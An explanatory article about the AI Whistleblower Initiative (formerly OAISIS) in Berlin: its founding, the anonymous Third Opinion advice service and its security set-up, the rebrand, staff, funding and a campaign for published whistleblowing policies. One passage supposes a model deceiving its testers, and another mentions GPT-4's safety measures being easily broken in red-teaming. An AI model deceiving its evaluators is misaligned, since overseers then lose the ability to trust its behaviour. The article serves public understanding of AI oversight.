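# The AI Whistleblower Initiative: its founding as OAISIS, its change of name and its growth under Karl Koch

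## How Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl started OAISIS in Berlin

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a small non-profit project in Berlin that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns about risk. It concentrates on frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl started it in 2024 as OAISIS and renamed it in July 2025. It offers people who work for or closely with these companies a first point of contact when they are unsure whether a worry is well founded or who could advise them. Most of the evidence about its early history comes from Koch, the organisation's own pages and Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., the German association that hosts it.

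Whistleblowing means raising a concern about wrongdoing or danger, often by bypassing a manager. Koch described three channels for it in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 20 August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An internal report goes to senior management, a compliance team or the board. An external report goes to a regulator. A public disclosure goes to the press or straight to the public, usually after the other two channels have failed or seem hopeless.

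According to Koch, EU law protects people who go public if the regulator does not respond in time or if they have reason to suspect collusion, while US law offers almost no such protection. Whistleblower-Netzwerk warned in its annual report, *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*, that German law covers only people who use the designated reporting offices, so someone who goes instead to the authority that handles the subject loses protection. Most people first raise the matter inside the company. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That figure leaves out everyone who gave up before reaching the regulator.

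The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had been through something like this himself. In late 2022 he joined the red team for GPT-4, a group that tested the model for dangerous behaviour before OpenAI released it. He found the safety measures trivially easy to break and could get no answers from his contacts. He considered the press, asked friends in AI safety what they thought, and finally went to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI then removed him from the programme on the ground that he had talked to outsiders. Koch observed that people in this position often do not think of themselves as whistleblowers at all, since they have only gone one level up. (Labenz has since given money to Koch's organisation, so he is a friendly interviewer.)

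Koch first worked in the field in 2016, as a volunteer researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford centre for the study of large-scale risks, according to AIWI's staff profile *Karl Koch*. He worked on differential technological development, the idea that society should advance protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He then left the field, spent a few years as a management consultant in Hong Kong and founded a software business, which was acquired in 2023. He told Labenz that he had had "very different timelines" in those days. He returned after the arrival of ChatGPT convinced him that AI was moving faster than he and most others had expected.

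Nebl is a programmer. AIWI's *Maximilian Nebl* lists engineering and quality-assurance jobs at financial technology companies and work as a chief technology officer in logistics. At OAISIS he took on the technology, cyber security and operational security, which covers the working habits that keep a source's identity from leaking. These duties are at least half the work of an organisation that asks strangers to confide in it anonymously. According to Koch's profile, he handled everything else.

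### The race argument

Koch started from the arms race between AI developers rather than the plight of individual employees. He regarded the race as a root cause of other problems, such as companies skipping safety work. His reasoning was roughly that developers compete over many rounds, and each might accept a slower and safer pace if the others did the same. They can promise to do so, but rivals have little reason to believe a promise they cannot check, so cooperation depends on transparency. Insiders can provide some of that transparency because they can see whether a company is keeping its word.

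Koch gave no numbers, but a simple example with invented ones shows how the argument works. Companies A and B each release a model every round, and both promise full safety testing beforehand. If both keep the promise, each earns 3 points. If both skip the tests, each earns 1. If only one skips them, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, a company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does.

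Repetition can change this. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, so that the game lasts five rounds on average, and suppose A keeps testing until it learns that B has cheated, after which neither tests again. If B always tests, it can expect 15 in total. If B cheats and A finds out at once, B gets 5 and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 9. If A never finds out, B can expect 25. So the bargain depends on the chance that A learns of a breach in the round when it happens. Call that chance q, and the chance of another round d. Honesty pays for B when

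d × (1 + q) ≥ 1

With d at 0.8, q has to be at least 0.25. This is rather encouraging for Koch's idea, because a source of information that catches one breach in four would be enough to sustain the bargain. If d is below 0.5, however, the bargain fails even if every breach is exposed. A company that expects to win the race with its next model has little reason to care what its rival learns afterwards.

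The argument therefore assumes that the race is long and that companies would rather all be careful than all be reckless. It also assumes that some insider recognises the breach and is willing to report it, and that the rival hears the report and believes it. A lack of reports about company B can reassure company A only if B's staff would have reported a breach. Disclosure can also backfire, because A may well hurry if it learns from an insider that B is further ahead than anyone thought.

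Koch considered two kinds of transparency, whistleblowing and compute traceability, which means tracking the computing power that developers use to train their models. He left compute traceability to others, who have since taken it up. Records of computing power could reveal something about a rival's speed, but they could hardly show whether it had run its safety tests properly. An insider might know both. The legal research group LawAI similarly argues that governments can also learn about risks from safety evaluations, outside audits and incident reports, but that often only the people who built a model know enough to spot what is wrong with it.

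By the time OAISIS went public, its pitch no longer included the race. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), the press release for its first service, focused on employees who see something worrying and have nobody safe to ask. This case is easier to make because it holds even if the companies would never cooperate with each other.

### From an idea in 2023 to a launch in 2024

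In mid-2023 Koch thought the idea was probably premature, because OpenAI seemed to be taking safety seriously. The company had just set up its "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than people. Its announcement promised the team 20% of the company's computing power, though Koch recalled the figure as 10%.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it, and the company reinstated him within a week. Koch took this as a first sign that outsiders could not rely on things going well even at companies that said they cared about safety. He and his collaborators decided to move faster, and began their research in earnest in early 2024.

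Three developments at OpenAI that spring and summer made the subject much more prominent. The evidence is weakest for one of them, the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team. Koch and Labenz both link it to his taking security concerns to the board, but neither has first-hand knowledge, and the reason given in press reports in April 2024 was alleged leaking. Koch himself also mentions the sharing of information. The case may show a company punishing an employee for going to the board, but the alleged leaking could also explain the dismissal.

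The dispute over non-disparagement agreements is better documented. These are contracts in which employees promise not to criticise the company, in this case even after leaving it. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI was criticised in May 2024 for requiring departing staff to sign one if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the policy. In the toy model, such a contract lowers q. Speaking can cost employees their equity, so rivals and the public can no longer infer much from their silence.

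In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter calling for a "Right to Warn" about the dangers of AI. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's report to members, *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*, gives the letter as a reason for supporting people in the industry, who, it says, had to either keep quiet or risk their careers and heavy contractual penalties. OAISIS also cited the letter in its December press release and quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had spoken out about the non-disparagement clauses. The research was already under way, so none of this can have prompted the founding, but it gave the founders a public controversy to point to and a group of former insiders who knew the problem at first hand.

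OAISIS and Koch have given different figures for how many people the team spoke to in that research phase. In December 2024 OAISIS reported conversations with over 50 individuals in the field during roughly the previous year. In August 2025 Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that the team had talked to "well over 100" governance researchers and insiders during 2024. When Labenz then referred to a hundred insiders, Koch corrected him, saying, according to the transcript, "a hundred and seventy governance researchers and some insiders as well".

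Koch placed the conversations before the launch, so later interviews cannot explain the gap. The two counts may have used different definitions, and the lower one perhaps left out brief or informal exchanges. The figure of 170 may also be a transcription error. Labenz repeats it, but the transcript also has "Metra" for the evaluation group METR and "GPT o5" for GPT-5. "Over 50" is the safest figure because OAISIS gave it in writing at the time. Koch's correction matters more than the total for judging the research, because most of the people he consulted studied AI governance from outside and only "some" worked at the companies whose staff he hoped to help.

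Early 2024 is a better date for the founding of OAISIS than January 2025, though at that stage it was two people doing interviews and not a funded organisation. AIWI gives the earlier date, which fits the start of the research and the "year of research" that OAISIS claimed that December. The Information wrote that the founding had taken place "a year ago", in an article that AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances* dates to January 2026. Taken literally, that would mean about January 2025, but OAISIS had already launched Third Opinion on 12 December 2024. The later date is closer to when the project began to receive and spend money. Whistleblower Netzwerk recorded no income or spending for the project in 2023 or 2024, and the project's bank account held €1.94 at the end of 2024.

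### A project inside a German association

OAISIS's host, Whistleblower Netzwerk, is in Berlin, far from the people OAISIS set out to serve, most of whom work in and around San Francisco. Whistleblower Netzwerk has advised whistleblowers and lobbied for their legal protection since 2006. AIWI's profile of the host, *Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V*, calls it the largest whistleblower support organisation in Germany, but the field is small. The association had 100 members in mid-2024 and an income of less than €24,000 in 2023, so it could offer the founders experience and a legal home but little money.

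AIWI and Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the association that hosts it, describe the founding a little differently. AIWI writes on a recruitment page, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, that Koch and Nebl started the organisation. Whistleblower-Netzwerk told members in its report for 2024 that the association itself had launched OAISIS, on the initiative of experts from the start-up scene and together with them, but it did not name the two men. Both accounts can be true if the founders had the idea and the association gave OAISIS its legal existence.

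Whistleblower-Netzwerk is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or "e.V."), which under German law is a legal person that can hold money, employ staff and sign contracts. It lists AIWI in its accounts as one of its own projects, next to a whistleblower prize and a programme on environmental crime. It receives grants earmarked for AIWI, keeps the money in separate bank accounts and records the project's salaries as its own staff costs. It must spend that money on the charitable purposes in its statutes, and for AIWI it lists research, consumer advice, crime prevention and support for democratic government.

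So when AIWI calls itself independent, it is referring to how it works, not to its legal form. Koch is its managing director, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the association's entry in the German parliament's register of interest groups, names only the chair, Annegret Falter, and her deputy, Robert Bungart, as entitled to represent the association. Koch would presumably need their authority to enter a contract on its behalf. Being hosted by the association spared the founders the work of setting up their own charity, but made them dependent on another organisation's board and charitable status. They may intend this to be temporary, since AIWI says that the association "currently" hosts it, and one of AIWI's volunteers helps with "legal entity elements".

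Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)*, an entry last modified in March 2026, is almost certainly wrong to list AIWI's parent as Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers share information about their employers. AIWI names only Whistleblower Netzwerk as its host, and Whistleblower Netzwerk calls Psst a partner, with which AIWI published a report on protection for AI whistleblowers. Psst also has its own director, Rebecca Petras, who described its separate funding in Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

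## Third Opinion, the first service, December 2024

OAISIS launched Third Opinion on 12 December 2024 for people at frontier AI companies who have seen something worrying and cannot tell whether it matters. An insider sends an anonymous question, OAISIS puts it to independent experts, and the insider gets their answers. The service is free.

Insiders face difficulty partly because much of the work is so new that few people understand it, and there is little precedent for what is acceptable. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that a senior safety employee at a frontier company rated their inability to judge how severe risks were as an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower, though Koch warned that the sample was small.

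A second view would help, but every way of getting one has drawbacks. Office politics can stifle a discussion with colleagues. A message to an outside expert may break a non-disclosure agreement or reveal who is asking. Going public is riskier still, and many insiders don't want to harm their company over something that may turn out to be harmless. The founders concluded from their research interviews that people in this position tend either to stop feeling responsible or to take a personal risk.

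Koch and Nebl developed the idea with a former insider whom they did not name. Koch later described this person as one of the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024. That could mean William Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer who endorsed the launch, but the description fits several other people too, and neither founder has said it was him. In OAISIS's press release on launch day, before the service had a record to judge, Saunders called the organisation "the kind of resource that can help lab employees" with hard ethical choices, because it offered them a safe way to find out whether their employers were serving the public interest as they claimed.

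### From question to answer

AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the service's web page as it stood in August 2025, gives the fullest description of the procedure. The insider first writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that points to them or their employer. They send it through an anonymous form and receive login details. The organisation keeps no email address, so it cannot notify them of a reply, and they have to log in every day or two to check for one.

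Staff then arrange a call over anonymous calling software to sharpen the question and discuss whom to ask. They tell the insider to leave the camera off and not to give a real name. (At the launch the founders had written that users would never leave the submission platform. The call is a small step back from that, since a voice can be recognisable.)

Staff recruit experts for each question rather than keeping a standing panel, and the insider can propose names. This is sensible, because a specialist often knows which researcher could answer the question but does not dare to write to them. Experts see the question only after they agree not to disclose it, the answers or the fact that it came through Third Opinion. By default the insider is not told the experts' names but can ask for them. An expert may decline, and the insider can refuse to let the question go to anyone unnamed.

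The answers come back through the same anonymous tool, often after several weeks, and staff relay any follow-up questions. If there is time and everyone agrees, the founders also offer a Delphi round, in which experts typically read one another's anonymized reasoning and revise their answers. The insider can stop the process at any point without giving a reason.

Staff delete the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or earlier if the insider asks. Experts can still remember a deleted conversation, and the terms allow them to draw on a question in their own research and publications, provided that nobody can trace it back to a conversation through Third Opinion.

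OAISIS illustrated Third Opinion with an example from the OpenAI dispute over non-disparagement agreements. A departing employee might suspect that the agreement her company wants her to sign is improper, but have never seen another one. Through Third Opinion, she could ask which non-disparagement terms are standard in Silicon Valley and which would be unacceptable or illegal, especially in an exit agreement.

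An employment lawyer can answer this from the law and from general practice. In an invented example, the lawyer might say that companies often pay extra severance to employees who sign, but that a threat to take back earned pay is far outside the norm. The employee can then compare her own agreement with that answer herself, so the lawyer never needs to learn which company wrote the agreement or what it contains.

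OAISIS called these threshold questions, and a second example shows how staff help write them. Tom works at the fictional Omega AI Labs, which does not publish its evaluations, the tests of what its models can do. He first asks whether the lab should publish them. On the call, he and the staff turn this into questions about what should decide whether a lab publishes, when it should hold back, and what precedents the leading labs have set. Two researchers Tom suggested and one the staff know answer the questions over three weeks. Tom uses their answers to argue for a policy change inside the company, and the matter does not become public.

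The service accepts a question if the insider can say yes to four conditions:

- The question relates to the development or deployment of frontier AI models.
- Behind it is a concern that the organisation may be acting against the public interest, now or in the future.
- The concern is not yet public.
- The insider is worried about approaching relevant experts directly.

People who are unsure whether they qualify should submit their question anyway. The first two conditions are loose in practice, since AIWI lists topics as varied as ignored red-team findings, the automation of AI research without oversight, unfair pay and lobbying. The other two restrict the service to people who need a go-between, and someone who can safely call an expert has little to gain from it.

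### "Not quite" a whistleblowing service

When the founders announced Third Opinion, they asked whether it was a whistleblowing service and answered "Not quite." They said its only purpose was to help people judge whether a concern was well founded. They did not support sharing confidential information with third parties through it, and using it did not oblige anyone to act on what they learned. Its rules also forbid experts from advising anyone to break a contract.

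This distance is useful because someone who only wants to know whether a clause is normal may be put off by a service that treats them as a whistleblower. The founders also argued that companies benefit, because an employee who cannot get clarity in private may seek it by leaking a concern that could prove to be a false alarm.

The difference was harder to see from the outside. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #95*, an issue of his weekly survey of AI news, listed Third Opinion as a free consultation service "for potential lab whistleblowers". The difference has since become even harder to see. By July 2026, AIWI presented the service on its home page as the start of a path that can lead to specialised lawyers and help with legal costs. Users can still stop once they have their answer, and AIWI says it hopes that most worries end there, but an employer who reads that page is unlikely to care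 much about the distinction.

### The safeguards and their limits

The form works only over Tor, a network that passes a connection through several encrypted relays to hide its origin from the receiving site. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, free, open-source software that newsrooms and non-profits use to receive confidential tips. OAISIS runs its own copy on dedicated machines in Germany and encrypts the disks and the database. It avoids rented servers shared by several customers, because processor flaws have sometimes allowed one customer's program to read another's data.

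Staff read the questions on computers that run Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a machine into isolated compartments, so a malicious file that infects one should not reach the others. The compartments for trusted work have firewalled connections, and the rest have either no connection or one that runs through Tor. The passwords are at least as hard to guess as the results of 200 coin tosses.

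None of this protects an insider who writes from a computer their employer monitors. AIWI concedes that complete security is impossible and that many of the weak points are on the user's side. It advises people to avoid work machines and to connect from a public network they don't normally use. It also suggests using a language model that runs on their own computer to rewrite the question, since a colleague might recognise their style.

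At the launch, the founders also admitted that they could imagine a court forcing them to hand over any conversation they had not yet deleted, although they have no legal duty to volunteer what people send them. Encryption offers little protection here, because staff have to be able to read the questions. A conversation with a lawyer would normally be privileged, meaning that a court could not demand it, but Third Opinion is not a law practice. The remaining defences are to delete conversations early and to keep anything worth seizing out of the question. The ban on confidential details therefore protects the insider at least as much as the company.

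Mowshowitz saw "obvious trust concerns with a new project like this" and advised readers to verify the technology before sharing anything too sensitive. They can check some of it. Koch pointed out that the reports of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the software, are public. But these reports cover GlobaLeaks in general, not how OAISIS has set up its own server or how careful its staff are, so an insider has to trust OAISIS on both.

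### Can a question without details get a useful answer?

To protect anonymity, AIWI asks insiders to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out who sent it. Within that limit, the question should be as specific as possible, because a vague one may bring generic answers or none.

These two instructions conflict, as a rough calculation shows. Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide could observe the most serious problems. Suppose there are 3,000, and each detail in a question is true of one in ten of them, independently of the other details. One detail leaves 300 people who could have written the question, two leave 30 and three leave 3. Follow-up questions add details too, so a long exchange is more likely to identify the person than a short one.

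The non-disparagement question mostly avoids this problem. Many departing employees receive the same agreement, so any of them could have asked it, and an outsider can state the general legal rule without knowing the case. Questions about publishing evaluations or handling safety complaints are similar, so Third Opinion should work well for them too.

The service is much less promising for technical concerns. A researcher might suspect that an unreleased model is deceiving its testers. If she asks what deception in a model generally looks like, she will probably be told what she already knows, but describing what the model did may identify the project and herself. Koch doubted that someone in this position could explain the problem to a regulator, who would lack the expertise. An outside expert would understand the subject but wouldn't have the facts of the case.

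AIWI also has trouble ensuring that its experts are independent. It promises experts who have no meaningful involvement with the insider's organisation, but it asks only what type of organisation that is, so staff can hardly rule out ties to the specific employer. The insider could check only by asking for the experts' names, which AIWI does not give by default, and anyone who works at a well-connected company would be wise to do so.

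The experts may also be wrong, and AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the answer will be correct. False reassurance seems worse to me than a false alarm here, because an insider who is wrongly reassured will probably drop the matter, while one who is wrongly alarmed may go on to a lawyer, who can look at the documents.

Nathan Labenz's time on the GPT-4 red team is the closest thing to a test case for Third Opinion, though he has volunteered, raised funds and donated to Koch's organisation. He told Koch that if Third Opinion had existed in late 2022, he would have used it to check his concerns and make a plan. He might still have gone to the board, and OpenAI might still have removed him for skipping a level. But he thinks he would have avoided talking to outsiders, which was the reason OpenAI gave for removing him.

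Part of this is convincing. Labenz recalled a group of perhaps two dozen testers who received little guidance and no feedback on their reports. He could have asked how a company should test a much more capable model before release without naming the company. He would still have been consulting outsiders, but under a promise of confidentiality and without describing GPT-4.

Other parts of his story are less encouraging. A friend suggested going to the board because OpenAI was a non-profit and its board was there for such things. An expert who did not know the company could have recommended boards in general but could not have given him that reason. Labenz also feared that OpenAI had no working safety measures, and no independent expert could have known otherwise. When ChatGPT came out a few weeks after his removal, he concluded that the company had better measures than it had been willing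 to tell him about.

Real cases would be better evidence than these examples, but neither OAISIS nor AIWI has published any usage figures for Third Opinion. Koch gave none in his interview eight months after the launch. The service was still open in mid-2026, when AIWI listed the Tor form among its contact channels. A low number would be hard to interpret. Koch expected perhaps dozens of the most critical cases in total, and Labenz observed that nobody might ever call if companies behaved well. A lack of calls could also mean that insiders had not heard of the service or did not trust it.

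## The change of name in July 2025, and the people and money behind the organisation

OAISIS became AIWI on 25 July 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter sent the day before, described the organisation as "soon to be known as AIWI" but was still signed "The OAISIS Team". The organisation then announced the change on the social network Bluesky. Koch was due to speak on 30 July at National Whistleblower Day, an event on Capitol Hill in Washington.

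In its post, the AI Whistleblower Initiative presented the rebrand as "strengthening our commitment to supporting whistleblowers & insiders in AI" and said that its "work & values stay the same". In a second post four minutes later, it promised to help people find money for the costs of raising a concern. The announcement accounts for the word "Whistleblower" in the new name, but does not explain why the organisation dropped the old name or why it did so that week. Less than four weeks later, Koch told The Cognitive Revolution how the organisation began, but he went straight from the research phase to the launch of Third Opinion without explaining the change or mentioning the name OAISIS.

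The capitals in the old name, OAISIS, suggest an acronym, but the press release for Third Opinion, the July newsletter and the host association's annual reports all use it without spelling it out. It may be "oasis" with an "I" added so that it contains "AI". The image of a refuge would suit a service for people with nobody safe to ask, but this is a guess.

### The wording changed before the name

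At its launch in December 2024, OAISIS described itself as a non-profit for "AI professionals who seek to address critical concerns in the public interest". The press release does not contain the word "whistleblower". The founders had also answered "Not quite" to their own question about whether Third Opinion was a whistleblowing service.

The founders avoided the whistleblower label in English, but their host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, was already using it in German. In a holiday letter to members that same month, it called OAISIS its "KI-Whistleblower-Projekt" (AI whistleblower project) and said that the platform would let people in the AI industry report wrongdoing and breaches of the law, as well as discuss ethical concerns with experts.

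By July 2025 the founders had also changed how they described their work. Their newsletter of 24 July, still under the old name, gave the mission as "Supporting AI Insiders and Whistleblowers". On a recruitment page published after the change of name, the AI Whistleblower Initiative mentions only whistleblowers in its opening line. It also claims to be the only organisation in the world that works solely on removing the barriers that insiders at frontier AI companies face.

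The wording has since partly reverted. In July 2026, AIWI's home page gave its mission as "Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns". AIWI did not explain the change. A possible reason is that, with "whistleblower" already in the name, the text beneath it can address people who would not call themselves whistleblowers.

The timing suggests a more practical motive for the change than the one in the announcement. The organisation was about to launch a campaign with more than 30 partners in front of congressional staff, journalists and established whistleblower groups, few of whom probably knew what OAISIS was. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's press release for the launch, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), used the new name with the old one in brackets.

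The team may also have settled on the name rather late. It had just contributed research to the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, compares AI companies. The newsletter still credited this work to OAISIS. But the team might equally have chosen the new name in the spring and waited for a big occasion to use it, and AIWI has not linked the two events.

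### What a plain name gains and what it costs

The case for a plain name is strong if insiders do not know where to turn. Labenz told his listeners that over 90% of the people in the organisation's survey of frontier AI employees could not name a single whistleblower support organisation. Someone who searches for help for AI whistleblowers has a fair chance of finding a group with that name. "OAISIS" looks like a misspelling and sounds like "oasis" when a guest says it on a podcast. (The new acronym has some of the same trouble: the transcript of Koch's interview garbles the organisation's web address at one point.)

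The drawback of the new name is that some people will not want the label "whistleblower". Koch told Labenz that many people hear "whistleblowing" and think of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* found it uncomfortable even to ask about their own company's whistleblowing procedures. Such a person might well hesitate to open a newsletter at work if the sender had "whistleblower" in its name.

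Nobody has measured how much the new name raises the number of insiders who find AIWI, or how much it cuts the share of them who then dare to write. Contacts rise if the number grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. For example, if three times as many insiders find AIWI but the share who write halves, contacts rise by 50%.

The mix of people would also change, which seems the more serious worry. Someone who has already decided to report a crime will probably not be put off by the word "whistleblower", and may be looking for it. People who only have a question are the most likely to stay away, and the founders built Third Opinion for them. Keeping the name Third Opinion for the service reduces the problem, at least for those who find the service before the organisation.

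### The people

OAISIS publicly presented two co-founders in December 2024, and in June 2026 AIWI's team page listed ten people. Koch is managing director, and Nebl is responsible for technology and security. The page lists Kosmas Zittel, the managing director of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, as a "Partner" who contributes his experience and contacts in supporting people with concerns.

Indah Harahap runs communications and campaigns. Jenny Huzell, the founder's associate, works on operations and keeps in touch with insiders. Jean Jeptoo, a legal fellow, works on legal frameworks for people in AI companies who want to raise concerns, and Chandini Stensel is a consultant for research and communications. Three volunteers help with general management, technical systems and design.

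Some of these people must have joined fairly recently, because Whistleblower-Netzwerk reported that fundraising had allowed the project to add two paid members of staff in 2025, though it did not name them. The team page marks the volunteers but does not show which of the others are paid, so the number of full-time posts is uncertain, though it is certainly smaller than ten.

Three of the ten work mainly on communications or design, and one works mainly on law. None of the short descriptions mentions a job at a frontier AI company. AIWI needs less in-house expertise because it brings in experts for each question and refers people to lawyers elsewhere. But it therefore relies on outsiders to judge most technical concerns, which makes the identity of its advisers more important.

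The organisation has said very little publicly about its advisers. At the launch, OAISIS wrote that "senior advisors and collaborators in AI, the law, and journalism" supported its work, but it did not name them. William Saunders endorsed the launch, but the press release does not describe him as an adviser. The 2026 team page lists no advisers.

AIWI comes closest to naming an adviser on a page about its contributions to other people's research. The page says that The Future Society, a think tank, thanked AIWI in a July 2025 policy brief for expertise provided through Koch and Abra Ganz. It does not give Ganz's role, and Ganz was not on the team page a year later. Discretion can be justified, since an adviser who works in the industry may be taking a risk, but without names, insiders cannot check whether any adviser has ties to the company they work for.

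Koch's title varies between sources. The 2024 press release calls both him and Nebl "co-founder". The July 2025 press release calls Koch "founder", and he introduced himself that way to Labenz in August, although the episode's description lists him as "Co-Founder". The team page lists Koch as "Founder" and Nebl as "Co-Founder". AIWI still writes that the two men started and lead the organisation, so the change probably reflects Koch's role as its public face. There is no sign of a dispute over who founded it.

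### The money

The best-documented award to the organisation comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and now a major donor to work on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $251,000 from Tallinn for the "general support of OAISIS", payable to Whistleblower-Netzwerk. The organisation can decide how to spend the money. The award is listed under the old name, so a search for AIWI will not find it.

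Twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, each estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. Tallinn specified in a similar way how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software then used this information to divide the budget, and Tallinn could make final adjustments.

The recommenders worked in three groups, or tracks. The Main Track gave OAISIS $197,000 and the Freedom Track gave it $55,000, which add up to the published total, apart from rounding. The Fairness Track and a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates gave it nothing. The award was about 0.7% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in the round.

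Two of the recommenders already knew the organisation. Labenz, who has given money to the project and helped it raise more, was one of six on the Main Track. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written warily about Third Opinion at its launch, was one of three on the Freedom Track. The fund published its figures by track, not by person, so they don't show whether Labenz backed the award or stood aside. Either way, the award is weaker evidence of outside approval than the panel's size of twelve suggests.

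### Did the money arrive?

The fund also warned that some of its recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult to arrange. The German parliament's register of interest groups, the Lobbyregister, requires associations to name their largest donors. According to the register, the National Philanthropic Trust UK gave Whistleblower-Netzwerk between €220,001 and €230,000 in 2025, earmarked for AIWI.

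The trust is a charity that manages other people's giving, so the money may have originally come from someone else. Tallinn's $251,000 would fall within the register's range if the euro were worth between $1.09 and $1.14. The euro was worth slightly more than that for most of the second half of 2025, so the match is close but not exact.

The association received between €350,001 and €360,000 in gifts that year, which makes it more likely that the trust passed on Tallinn's money. The trust's gift and a grant of at least €80,001 from the Wau Holland Foundation for a whistleblower prize leave less than €60,000 for all other donors, so a separate payment of $251,000 would not fit. The alternative, which seems less likely, is that Tallinn's money had not arrived by the end of 2025 and someone else funded the trust's gift. In any case, it would be a mistake to add the two sums together without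 further evidence.

AIWI probably has smaller donors too. The register names only those who give more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total, so a gift of €30,000 in 2025 would not have appeared. Labenz's donations are an example of gifts below the reporting threshold. AIWI states on its *Support Us* page that it relies solely on donations, which it accepts in ordinary currency and cryptocurrency. It can issue tax receipts to donors in the EU but not easily to those elsewhere, which is a handicap for a project whose natural supporters live largely in California.

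### What this means for independence

Tallinn, AIWI's best-known funder, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and was an early investor in DeepMind, so he has had a financial interest in companies whose staff AIWI hopes to help. This deserves more attention than state funding, since the association reported no public grants above €10,000 for 2025.

There is no evidence that he has influenced its work. In its July 2025 press release, AIWI criticised Anthropic and Google DeepMind by name for keeping their whistleblowing policies private. Donors are perhaps more likely to influence which subjects it covers than to press it to protect a company. Third Opinion also accepts questions about political bias and lobbying, but donors who fear catastrophic risks from AI may be less interested in these.

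AIWI depends on its host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, for its legal existence and bank account, but the host has come to depend on AIWI too. The earmarked gift made up between 61% and 66% of all the gifts the association received in 2025. It was larger than the association's total gift income for 2024, which was no more than €160,000 according to Lobbyregister. The association's board could in principle overrule Koch, but it would risk losing its largest source of money. Zittel is both managing director of the host and a partner in the project, which probably helps in everyday matters but would be awkward in a serious disagreement.

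The more immediate danger is running out of money. At an assumed cost of roughly €60,000 a year per full-time employee, €225,000 pays for fewer than four people for one year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows where additional money from other donors would go. Whistleblower-Netzwerk would get nothing from an extra $5 million, but $300,000 from an extra $15 million. The recommenders evidently thought it could use more than twice what it had been awarded, but saw more urgent uses for the first $5 million.

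Whistleblower-Netzwerk has already struggled to keep another project funded. It told members in December 2024 that large foundations often pay to start new projects, but that money to keep them going is much harder to find. Its programme for environmental whistleblowers had started that year with a grant from the German Postcode Lottery. The grant ended as planned in June 2025, several applications for new funding failed, and the association could no longer staff the programme at its previous level.

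## From direct support to public campaigning and legal work, 2025 and 2026

AIWI launched a campaign called "Publish Your Policies" on Capitol Hill in Washington on 30 July 2025, five days after taking its new name. It asked frontier AI companies to make their whistleblowing policies public. Such a policy sets out who may report, what they may report and to whom, how the company investigates, and how it protects people who report. AIWI tracked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Only OpenAI had published its policy, in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its non-disparagement agreements.

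The launch newsletter, AIWI's *AI Companies*, lists 33 supporters, 14 from the whistleblowing field and 19 from AI, though no AI company signed. The first group includes Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. The second includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the Future of Life Institute. A few supporters already had ties to AIWI, such as its host association and its donor Nathan Labenz.

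The campaign focused on internal channels because most people use them first. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of the agency's award recipients had done so. In December 2025 AIWI added that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who had first reported internally.

One figure covers people who won awards and the other covers people who suffered retaliation, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to risk. If both described the same group, people who went to their employer first would have faced about six times the risk of retaliation that others did. Some gap is natural, since an employer can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about.

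### What AIWI asked companies to publish

A campaign page of the same name, AIWI's *AI Companies*, grades companies by how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company states that it has a policy, promises not to retaliate and gives a contact address or hotline. All six companies met Level 0.

Level 1 requires companies to publish the policy itself, so that outsiders can read whom it protects, which kinds of wrongdoing it covers, how long an investigation takes, how to appeal and which outside authorities an employee can approach. AIWI treats this as the minimum and points out that the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro already publish theirs.

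Level 2 requires evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, the share of reporters who have since left the company, and how satisfied reporters were with the process. None of the six companies published such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study which found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

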